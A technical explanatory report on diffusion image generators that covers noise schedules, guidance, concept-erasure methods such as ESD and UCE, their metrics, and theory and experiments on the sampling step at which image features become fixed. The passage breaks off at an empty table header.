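# When concepts form during diffusion sampling, and what that means for erasing them

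## How image generators turn noise into pictures, and what erasing a concept means

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly removing some of it. Each pass through the network is called a denoising step. Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of such models, turns a written prompt into a picture in a few dozen steps. Concept erasure aims to stop a trained model from producing a particular thing that a prompt can name, such as an object, a person, a painter's style, nudity, or violence. Different properties of an image become fixed at different steps, so an erasure method that acts at only some steps may start too late or stop too early to remove its target.

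People erase concepts because models trained on pictures from the web reproduce sexual material and imitate living artists, and because the other remedies are weak or require a lot of computing. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) pointed out that anyone with the code could switch off the safety filter bundled with the first Stable Diffusion. Version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data, still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

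### Adding noise and taking it away

Training begins by spoiling good pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ according to

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

The timestep $t$ is the noise level, on a scale that usually runs to 1,000. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much of the picture remains, and it is close to 1 when $t$ is small and close to 0 when $t$ is 1,000. Given a schedule of small noise amounts $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_{1000}$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to $t$. This closed form lets a training program add the noise for any level in one step instead of hundreds.

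For each training example the program draws an image, a random $t$ and a random $\varepsilon$, builds $x_t$, and has the network predict the noise from $x_t$ and $t$. The loss is the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

The model uses the same weights $\theta$ at every noise level and takes $t$ as one of its inputs. A change to the weights intended for one part of the run can therefore affect the rest.

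A network that predicts the noise also predicts the clean image. Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ gives

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two predictions as mathematically equivalent. So at every step of a run there is a provisional finished picture that a researcher can take out and look at. When Ho and colleagues did so, large-scale features appeared first and details last.

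Generation runs the process backwards. The original sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1{,}000$, subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this a thousand times. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training loss depends only on the mixture at each noise level and not on the path between levels. A sampler may therefore skip most of them. In the deterministic version of their method, DDIM, one step from timestep $t$ to a lower timestep $s$ is

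$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Each step estimates the clean image, then adds back as much of the predicted noise as belongs at the next noise level. Song and colleagues reported getting good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with the original procedure, without retraining. The deterministic version is also useful for experiments on timing, because the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole result. A researcher can therefore rerun the same generation with one thing changed at one step and attribute the difference to that change.

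Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it does all this on a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns a picture into a smaller array, the latent $z$. A network with a U-shaped layout, the U-Net, removes noise from $z$, and a decoder turns the last latent, $z_0$, back into pixels. The formulas above hold with $z$ in place of $x$, but seeing a provisional picture requires passing $\hat z_0$ through the decoder.

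### Counting the steps

Steps and timesteps run in opposite directions, which causes much confusion in this literature. This report counts steps up from the start of generation. In a 50-step run, step 0 (the noisiest) is near $t=1{,}000$, step 25 is near $t=500$, and step 49 (the last) is near $t=0$. "Early" always means high noise and large $t$.

The word "near" is needed because samplers start and end at slightly different timesteps. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways of choosing 50 timesteps from 1,000. "Leading" spacing, which *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted, starts a 50-step run at $t=981$ and ends it at $t=1$. "Trailing" spacing starts at 1,000 and ends at 20. The difference is about one sampling step, too small to change any conclusion about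 early and late. Loose labels are a bigger problem. For instance, Gandikota and colleagues caption a figure "t=10" to mean position 10 in a 50-step run, although $t$ is the noise level in their equations.

Equal steps do not add equal amounts of picture. In Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the weights at $t=500$ are about 0.53 on the image and 0.85 on the noise. They become equal at about $t=355$, or roughly step 32 of 50, so the noise outweighs the image for nearly two thirds of the run.

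Lin and colleagues calculated that even at the last timestep of the noise schedule, $t=1{,}000$, the training input is $0.068\,x_0 + 0.998\,\varepsilon$, so about 7% of the image leaks through. The leaked signal is the coarsest information, such as the average of each colour channel, and the network learns during training to preserve it. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is zero. The network preserves that average too, so the images come out at medium brightness even when the prompt is "Solid black color". The start of the run thus fixes the brightness, and the prompt fails to change it. The problem went away when the researchers changed the schedule, retrained the network, and made sampling start from the last timestep.

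### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder, usually the one from CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token, a word or piece of a word. These vectors reach the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. If $f$ stands for the image features at some layer and $c$ for the text vectors, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad Q=fW_Q,\; K=cW_K,\; V=cW_V ,$$

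where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Each location in the image has a query $Q$, which the layer compares with the key $K$ of every token. The better the match, the more of that token's value $V$ flows into that location. This happens in many layers and at every denoising step. The text vectors stay the same throughout; only the image features change.

Other layers also carry knowledge of what things look like. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, one made with the word "car" in the prompt and one without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention, in which image locations attend to one another, helped build the car in both pictures. A half-formed object can therefore keep developing after the word for it is removed from the prompt. Some newer generators have no separate cross-attention layers. *Erasing Concepts, Steering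 Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes Flux as passing text and image together through transformer layers.

On its own, cross-attention follows prompts rather weakly. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they dropped the label from a random share of examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step the network then runs both ways, and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction through the other:

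$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \alpha\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the guidance direction, the difference that the prompt makes at this step. With $\alpha=0$ the prompt has no effect, with $\alpha=1$ the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values move the result further from the unprompted prediction. Stable Diffusion experiments often use $\alpha=7.5$. Ho and Salimans wrote the same formula with a weight $w=\alpha-1$, so their values are lower by one. Stronger guidance makes the images fit the prompt better but also resemble one another more.

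Users soon found that the formula could also steer images away from a concept. Replacing the unprompted prediction with the prediction for an unwanted prompt makes each step move away from what that prompt describes. The unwanted prompt is called a negative prompt, and using one is the simplest way to erase a concept.

### Three ways to erase

Concept erasure differs from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training images. Nobody can list all the images from which a model learned what nudity looks like, so erasure methods target the concept itself. Xie and colleagues classify these methods by the part of the model each one changes, but an older division into fine-tuning, closed-form editing, and intervention during sampling is more useful for questions of timing.

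Fine-tuning trains the finished model further, using a loss that penalises the concept. This takes some computing time and produces a new set of weights.

Closed-form editing also changes the weights, by solving an equation once instead of training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE, 2024) rewrites the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. For every target concept $c_i$ it needs a harmless replacement $c_i^*$, the anchor concept: "dog" might stand in for a breed, or "painting" for a painter. It also needs a list of concepts $c_j$ to protect. The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

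$$\sum_{i}\big\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\big\|^2 + \sum_{j}\big\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\big\|^2 ,$$

so that the target's words produce the anchor's keys and values while protected words keep their own. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_j W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

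A successor called RECE takes under three seconds per concept. The equation does not contain $t$, and the text vectors stay constant during a run, so the edit changes the same keys and values at step 0 and step 49.

Methods that intervene during sampling change how an image is computed without changing the model's weights. They include negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which adds a guidance term pointing away from unsafe content. Some check the partial image and act only when the target concept appears in it. Because these methods can start and stop at any step, they are well suited to studying timing. However, anyone who has the weights can run the sampler without them.

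### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method that later work most often builds on or compares itself with is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, from Gandikota and colleagues. It is a fine-tuning method that needs no images, only the name of the concept. Write $\theta^*$ for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ for the copy in training. The aim is a model in which an image becomes less probable the more it looks like concept $c$:

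$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

with $\eta$ as the strength of the erasure. Applying Bayes' rule to the denominator and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big].$$

In a diffusion model, noise predictions stand in for these gradients, so the expression translates directly into a training target. The loss is

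$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\Big(\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2 .$$

The inner bracket is the guidance direction again, now with a minus sign. A thousand rounds of training are enough. In each round, the copy generates a partly denoised image of the concept, the frozen model predicts the noise in that image with and without the concept's name, and training moves the copy's own prediction towards the negated combination of those two predictions.

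Putting the target into the guidance formula shows the effect at generation time. If training succeeds perfectly and the unprompted prediction doesn't change, the guided prediction for the erased concept becomes $\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\alpha\eta\,[\dots]$. With $\alpha=7.5$ and $\eta=1$, typing the concept's name pushes the image away from the concept as strongly as it used to pull the image toward it.

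The loss depends on the timestep $t$ but does not restrict it, and ESD trains on all timesteps. Its erasure window, the range of steps at which an eraser acts, is therefore the whole run. This makes ESD the baseline for judging any method with a narrower window.

Gandikota and colleagues offer two variants. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure works mainly when the prompt names the concept. They recommend it for artists' styles. ESD-u retrains the other layers and suppresses the concept whatever the prompt, which suits nudity because it often appears in images when the prompt doesn't ask for it. On the 4,703 prompts mentioned above, ESD-u cut the images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ removes more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated images. Setting $\eta=1$ erased 83% of nudity and lowered the accuracy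 of unrelated object images by 7%, while $\eta=10$ erased 92% and lowered it by 34%.

The researchers' further claim that nobody can circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights, was too strong. Xie and colleagues review later attacks that brought erased concepts back through specially constructed prompts or a search through the model's internal representations.

### Scoring an eraser

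The main measure of erasure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of $N$ test prompts $p_i$ for which the erased model $G$ still produces the concept $c$ according to an automatic classifier $f$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(G(p_i))=c\big].$$

A lower score is better. The prompts may be ordinary ones or deliberate attacks, and the two can give very different scores for the same model. Xie and colleagues call this formula "Erasure Success Rate", also with lower as better, so the name alone doesn't show whether a high score is good or bad.

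How much an ASR tells us depends on the classifier's accuracy and on how often it detected the concept before erasure. Gandikota and colleagues found that the usual nudity detector, NudeNet, raises too many false alarms for male genitalia, so they had to check those images by hand. In their object tests, the classifier recognised a cassette player in just 15.6% of the images the unedited model generated of one, so the fall to 0.6% after erasure is weaker evidence than the fall from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns. Partial erasure is harder to detect. Erasing "parachute" sometimes removed the ribs of the canopy but left the parachute, and a classifier that relies on the ribs may count that as a success. ASR also measures only the finished image, so two erasers that fail at opposite ends of the sampling run can have the same score.

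Two further measures gauge what erasure cost on harmless prompts. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the prompt; higher means a better match. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real photographs. It runs both sets through an image-recognition network, summarises each set's features by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

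$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where lower means closer to the photographs. Gandikota and colleagues gave both for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 0.1561 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 14.50 | 0.1592 |
| ESD-u, $\eta=1$ | 13.68 | 0.1585 |
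| ESD-u, $\eta=3$ | 17.27 | 0.1586 |
| SLD, medium setting | 16.90 | 0.1594 |
| SLD, maximum setting | 18.76 | 0.1583 |

The CLIP scores hardly change. Real photographs score lowest, and the stronger ESD setting scores slightly higher than the weaker one, although it did twice the damage to object images (14% against 7%). So a steady CLIP score is weak evidence that an eraser has left the rest of the model intact.

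FID is more sensitive but ignores the prompt, so a model that drew the wrong objects could still score well if the images looked good. A lower FID also doesn't always mean a better model. Mild erasure of nudity appears to improve on the original model's score here, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, COCO contains no nudity and the edited model's images resemble the reference set more closely. The SLD rows come from that method's own paper. When Gandikota and colleagues ran SLD themselves, they got 18.71 and 25.29 instead of 16.90 and 18.76, a gap larger than many of the differences researchers use to rank methods.

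## Why an image settles on one alternative at a particular noise level

The training pictures largely determine the order in which properties of an image become fixed. Most of the variation in a photograph is coarse, so coarse structure survives heavier noise than fine detail does. Larger differences between alternatives also take more noise to hide, and a horse differs more from a truck than from a deer.

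### Coarse shapes before fine detail

A picture is a sum of wave patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges, hair and brushwork. In natural images the power at frequency $f$ falls off roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ often near 2, and *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) uses this fact to explain why diffusion models work from coarse to fine. Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency. With $\alpha=2$ and a constant $C$ for the overall strength of the image, the mixing formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

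$$\mathrm{SNR}(f,t)=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\cdot\frac{C}{f^{2}} .$$

During generation, $\bar\alpha_t$ rises, and each frequency emerges from the noise when its signal-to-noise ratio passes 1. A frequency twice as high needs $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ to be four times as large. On Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the finest detail above the noise becomes about five times finer between step 5 and step 25 of a 50-step run.

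*Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) points out that the network can recover only what stands out from the noise. *Diffusion Probabilistic Model Made Slim* (2022) derives the best possible denoiser under the simplifying assumption that it is a linear filter, and that filter also restores low frequencies before high ones.

Stable Diffusion removes noise from latents, not pixels, so the argument needs latents to have a similar spectrum. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports a similar decay in the latents of recent image and video models. There is also a direct measurement of progress at each frequency. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compares the provisional clean image at each step with the finished one, using

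$$\gamma(f,t)=1-\frac{|X_0(f)-X^{\text{pred}}(f,t)|^2}{|X_0(f)|^2},$$

where $X_0(f)$ and $X^{\text{pred}}(f,t)$ are the parts of the finished and provisional images at frequency $f$. The index reaches 1 when the two agree, and it rises early for low frequencies. The brightness fault that Lin and colleagues found is the extreme case, because the average of a colour channel has the lowest frequency of all.

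Calculating when an image settles on a horse rather than a deer requires adding up all the evidence that separates the two. Frequency alone isn't enough, because the animals differ in outline, colour and texture, and each of these spreads over many frequencies.

### A choice between two alternatives

Suppose that images come in two equally common classes and that a single direction in image space separates them. Along that direction the classes have means $+m$ and $-m$, and each has variance 1, so $m$ is half the distance between the classes measured in units of the spread within each. Mixing in noise shrinks the means to $\pm a$, where

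$$a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m ,$$

and leaves the variance at $\bar\alpha_t+(1-\bar\alpha_t)=1$. The density of noisy images along this direction is therefore

$$p(x)\;\propto\; e^{-(x-a)^2/2}+e^{-(x+a)^2/2}\;\propto\; e^{-x^2/2}\cosh(ax).$$

The slope of its logarithm, known as the score, shows in which direction noisy images become more probable:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)=-x+a\tanh(ax)\;\approx\;(a^2-1)\,x\quad\text{near } x=0 .$$

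When $a$ is below 1, the slope points towards the centre and the density has a single peak, halfway between the classes. When $a$ is above 1, the slope near the centre points outward and the density has one peak for each class, with a dip between them. The density changes from one peak to two at $\bar\alpha_t=1/m^2$. For two very different classes with $m=10$, this is $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, about step 3 of 50 on Stable Diffusion's schedule. For two similar classes with $m=2$, it is $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$, about step 24.

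The choice begins at the split. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a noisy image at position $x$ belongs to the plus class are $2ax$. At the centre of the plus class, $x=a$, they are $2a^2$, which at $a=1$ means an 88% probability. But individual images scatter around that centre, and about 16% of noisy plus-class images still lie on the minus side at $a=1$, compared with about 2% at $a=2$. The pair with $m=10$ reaches $a=2$ near step 10, so its choice spreads over several steps.

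In this calculation, a prompt changes how common the two classes are. If a new prompt makes the minus class 99 times as common as the plus class, it adds $-4.6$ to the log-odds. That outweighs the evidence in a typical plus-class image as long as $2a^2$ is below 4.6, or $a$ is below about 1.5. The new prompt could therefore overturn the choice until about step 7 for the pair with $m=10$ and about step 34 for the pair with $m=2$. The exact steps matter less than the gap between them, because the calculation assumes a perfect network and leaves out classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect.

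The calculation predicts that an image settles on a concept earlier the more that concept's images differ from those of the alternative. The timing therefore depends on the pair, so an image settles on a horse early when the alternative is a truck and later when it is a deer. When a concept is erased, the alternative is whatever replaces it, so the choice of anchor concept also affects the timing (a later section applies this to an apple, a fox and a celebrity). The calculation also gives no single time for "style". An image may settle early between a photograph and a line drawing, while two painters with the same palette and different brushwork may remain interchangeable until late.

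### Symmetry breaking, speciation and critical windows

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, described the split as symmetry breaking, the physics term for when a balanced state becomes unstable and a small disturbance tips the system to one side. Their simplest data set contains only two points, $+1$ and $-1$. They showed that the centre becomes unstable when $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ exceeds $\sqrt{\sqrt2-1}\approx0.644$. Before then, the sampler pulls the image back to the centre, so random fluctuations die away. Near the time when the centre becomes unstable, small fluctuations grow and determine the outcome. For larger data sets whose points are centred and equally far from the origin, they proved that some direction must become unstable by a time they could calculate.

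An experiment tested this on images by skipping the start of generation and feeding the network pure noise at later and later timesteps. For handwritten digits, small photographs and faces, image quality stayed roughly constant up to a threshold and then worsened sharply. Starting late from suitably chosen Gaussian noise improved the FID of five-step runs from 84.82 to 42.46 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. These results support the idea that little is decided early in generation. But FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it can't show when sampling settles on one class over another.

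A more general rule came from Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*. They named the split speciation, after the separation of species in evolution, and placed it where

$$\Lambda\,\bar\alpha_t=1 .$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which the images vary most. In the two-class example, $\Lambda=m^2+1$, so for well-separated classes the rule agrees with $\bar\alpha_t=1/m^2$. The derivation assumes two classes that dominate the variation in the data, a very large number of dimensions, and a network that has learned the score exactly.

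The researchers checked the rule with trained networks on five pairs of image classes. They paused each run, continued it twice with independent noise, and had a classifier judge whether the two results belonged to the same class. Agreement should rise from 50%, which is chance, to 100%, and in the Gaussian example it is about 77.5% at the predicted moment. The measured curves rose around the predicted times and nearly coincided once the researchers had rescaled them. The predictions, converted from the paper's time scale to $\bar\alpha_t$, are:

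| Data set | $\Lambda$ | $\bar\alpha_t$ at speciation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 3.05 | 0.33 |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.11 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR | 16.72 | 0.060 |
| LSUN | 60.52 | 0.017 |

Both ImageNet rows compare pandas with seashores, but the images in one have four times as many pixels. For those images, $\Lambda$ is about four times as large and the image settles on a class at a much noisier stage, because more pixels carry evidence about the class. So a commitment time measured on small images doesn't transfer directly to a model that generates larger ones, even for the same two concepts.

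*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) gives rigorous bounds on the short range of noise levels, called a critical window, in which a feature of an image appears or disappears. To find which features survive a given amount of noise, a researcher adds that noise to a finished image and denoises it again. If the image shows a brown cat, a little noise returns a brown cat, more noise returns a cat of any colour, and still more returns any image. The theorem covers mixtures of groups whose densities each have one peak and fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian.

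Noising for time $s$ multiplies distances by $e^{-s}$. If $w$ is the largest distance between the means of a brown-cat group and any cat group, noise hides the difference in colour after a time of about $\ln w$. If $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between a cat group and a group of something else, the image remains a cat until about $\ln\Delta$. Between these times the method returns cats of all colours, provided that cats resemble one another more than they resemble everything else. Apart from constants and slower-growing terms, both times follow the earlier rule that a difference vanishes when the shrunken distance is about 1. For groups nested within larger groups, Li and Chen proved that the model resolves distinctions in order from broadest to narrowest.

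Li and Chen tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by noising and denoising 250 images of cars on a 500-step schedule, then using CLIP to label size, colour intensity and background. Agreement with the original background fell by 25% between 480 and 490 noising steps, and agreement on size fell by 15% between 470 and 490. Colour intensity changed mainly between 450 and 470. In a 50-step sampling run, these ranges correspond to roughly steps 1 to 3 for size and background and steps 3 to 5 for colour. The frequency argument alone would not predict this order, because a car's colour is about as coarse a feature as its size. In a second test, on 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between 80 and 84 noising steps on a 100-step schedule, which corresponds to around steps 8 to 10 of a 50-step run. Both experiments are small and use one prompt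 each, and Li and Chen call them preliminary.

They also note that the theorem requires clearly separate groups, which colours are not. An orange car should need less noising to turn red or yellow than to turn purple. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed the assumption about the shape of the groups and obtained error bounds that do not grow with the number of dimensions. The later theorem applies to whatever distribution the sampler produces.

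### Where to put the critical moment

These works do not all measure the same moment. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the moment when a run becomes committed to a class (a definition by attribution) from the moment when the noisy density changes shape (a definition by geometry). The geometric definition can refer either to when the central peak becomes unstable or to when new peaks first appear away from it, and these moments can differ. The definition matters even for the two data points at $\pm1$. Raya and Ambrogioni located the instability in the sampler's total push on the image at $\bar\alpha_t\approx0.41$, but the density of the same noisy data doesn't split into two peaks until 0.5.

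Biroli and colleagues acknowledge that setting $\Lambda\bar\alpha_t$ equal to 1 is a convention, and that another number of similar size would work when $\Lambda$ is large. For pandas and seashores at 16 pixels, $\Lambda$ isn't large, and balancing signal against noise exactly would lower the predicted $\bar\alpha_t$ from 0.33 to 0.25. Experimenters add other conventions. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the agreement between paired images and takes the curve's steepest point as the speciation time. It also uses separate 50% thresholds for coarse and fine parts.

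Restarting from a paused image requires a sampler that adds fresh noise. In a deterministic run with a fixed prompt, the starting noise already determines the result, so commitment has to mean that the outcome would stay the same despite some change, such as added noise or a different prompt. Two studies that test different changes can therefore report different commitment steps for the same model without contradicting each other. The order in which several choices settle under a single definition is stronger evidence than any one step number.

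### Measurements on pairs of classes

Classes in real data are seldom equally common or equally varied. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, therefore tracked the remaining uncertainty about the class, given the noisy image. For Gaussian classes $i$ and $k$ this uncertainty changes fastest when

$$\lambda_{ik}(t)=\frac{\text{squared distance between the noisy class means}}{\text{variance within a noisy class}}$$

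is of order 1. If $\lambda_{ik}$ is much larger, the image has already settled between the two. If it is much smaller, the network's predictions for the two classes are almost the same and can't separate them. In the example above $\lambda=4a^2$. Every pair has its own $\lambda_{ik}$, so the theory itself assigns times to pairs. In tests on EDM2-XS, an image generator trained on ImageNet classes, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the measure picked out the noise levels at which class features appeared.

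*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint, gives the most detailed timing of pairs, covering all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Khilar paused 320 unprompted runs of EDM, a small image generator from NVIDIA, at 12 noise levels and restarted each run 12 times from each level, for a total of 46,080 restarts. A pair counted as decided once the share of restarts that switched to the other class stayed below a threshold. The table gives the median noise level at that point as $\sigma=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. Noise falls during sampling, so a higher $\sigma$ means an earlier decision.

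| Crossings allowed | Vehicle or animal | Vehicle or vehicle | Animal or animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

In every row, images settled between vehicle and animal at roughly twice the noise level at which they settled between two animals. But changing the threshold changes the values in each column by a factor of at least 2.4, as much as changing the kind of pair does. A method that needs less compute looks for the noise level where a classifier's scores split into two peaks. It ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, but rescaling the scores changed its absolute times by a median factor of 4.5. A Gaussian model built from each class's average image and pixel covariance predicted these splits with a correlation of 0.89, which is good support for the two-class calculation, at least on tiny images without prompts.

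Khilar's results also bear on the assumption that the model's score is exact. EDM's splits came, on average, at the same noise levels as those of real images with noise added. The splits of an older model, the original DDPM network, came about 20% too late, even after a correction for the classes it produced too often. The split also happens differently when one class is more common than the other. The single peak drifts towards the more common class and becomes that class's peak, and a separate peak for the rarer class appears later.

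If a class is settled within a window, the label should matter mainly during that window. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a test of this on DiT-XL, a transformer-based image generator. The model still drew a recognisable golden retriever when it received the label only between 0.2 and 0.7 of the time scale. When it received the label only outside that range, textures remained plausible but the subject came out much worse. A shorter window, one tenth of the scale, gave the fewest classification errors when placed at about 0.4.

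Prompts with several parts show early and late choices in one image. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, asked Flux for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday and got a night scene with a moon, already visible in the early provisional images. When they began with a dog and a bird and switched to the full prompt later, the scene stayed in daylight and the animals became a wolf and a bat. But the substitutes have to share the coarse shape of the final subjects, and starting from a prompt without a flying animal gave a sitting wolf with bat wings.

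## Switching the prompt partway through generation

Huberman and colleagues changed prompts during a run to get better pictures, but the same technique can measure when a concept becomes fixed in an image. If a model starts with "a realistic photo of a person", switches to "a realistic photo of an old person" at step 15, and still produces an old person, then the person's age was not yet fixed at step 15. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called Prompt-Conditioned Intervention (PCI) in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, and ran it on five image generators. PCI is the most direct measurement of when a concept becomes fixed, because it changes the prompt and checks the finished image. It needs no training and no access to the network's internals.

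### How the test works

The experimenter writes a base prompt that leaves the concept out and a concept prompt that adds it. Base images often contain the concept anyway, such as glasses in a portrait or mountains in a landscape, so the researchers screened out any seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) whose base image already showed it. When too few seeds were left, they also used the concept as a negative prompt during the base part of the run. The negative prompt was unreliable on its own, so the main experiments combined it with screening. The negative prompt may also bias the timing, because it pushes the partial image away from the concept and could make a common concept seem to settle earlier than in an ordinary run.

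Each run then starts from noise $x_T$ under the base prompt $P_b$ and changes to the concept prompt $P_c$ at timestep $t_s$:

$$x_{t_s}=\mathrm{Denoise}(x_T,P_b),\qquad x_0=\mathrm{Denoise}(x_{t_s},P_c).$$

The researchers repeated this with the switch at every step of the run. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, judged each finished image. In most experiments the judge was the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and it got a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a horse in the image. The share of "yes" answers over $N=100$ seeds is the Concept Insertion Success:

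$$C(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{the judge finds the concept in image } i\big],\qquad \tau=\frac{t_s}{1000}.$$

A full curve for one concept in one setting requires 5,000 finished images on a 50-step model. The researchers name computing time as one of the method's two main limitations.

To compare curves, they recorded where each one crosses a chosen level $q$:

$$\tau_q=\min\{\tau: C(\tau)\ge q\}.$$

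So $\tau_{50}$ marks the latest switch that works at least half the time, and $\tau_{70}$ the latest that works at least 70% of the time. **A larger $\tau$ means an earlier switch**, because $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0 during generation. If $\tau_{50}$ is 0.8, the concept must be added to the prompt by step 10 of 50 to have an even chance of appearing. If it is 0.4, the concept can be added as late as step 30. The gap $\tau_{70}-\tau_{50}$ measures how abruptly the success rate falls as the switch moves later. The success rate never rose with a later switch in any category or model, so it crosses each level only once.

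Insertion success measures when the *absence* of a concept becomes fixed. An eraser that works only at the beginning of a run creates the same situation, because the image starts without the concept and the prompt can still add it later. If the eraser stopped where insertion success crosses 50%, the concept would return about half the time, so the eraser would have to continue until insertion success was close to zero. SPARE, an erasure method covered in a later section, also switches prompts to choose its steps.

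### What settles early and what settles late

Three of the five models are ordinary diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD 2.1) and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) have U-Nets, and PixArt-alpha has a transformer. The other two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD 3.5) and FLUX.1-dev, are rectified-flow models, which learn to follow straight paths between noise and image. The concepts cover people's age, gender, ethnicity, clothing, accessories and physical traits, as well as actions, animals, objects, materials, colours, weather, season, time of day, venue and image style. Each concept appears in eight settings (a river in a landscape or in a street, for instance), giving about 800 descriptions.

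The list has no named people, nudity or violence, and its styles are broad categories, such as sketches and paintings, rather than those of individual artists. Estimating when the usual targets of erasure form therefore requires extrapolating from it.

Properties of the whole picture settled first. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had large crossing times, and their chances of insertion closed abruptly. Age and gender settled around the middle of the run, and ethnicity somewhat later in SD 2.1 and SDXL. Accessories were the human attribute that stayed open longest:

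| Model | $\tau_{50}$ | Run completed | $\tau_{70}$ | Run completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
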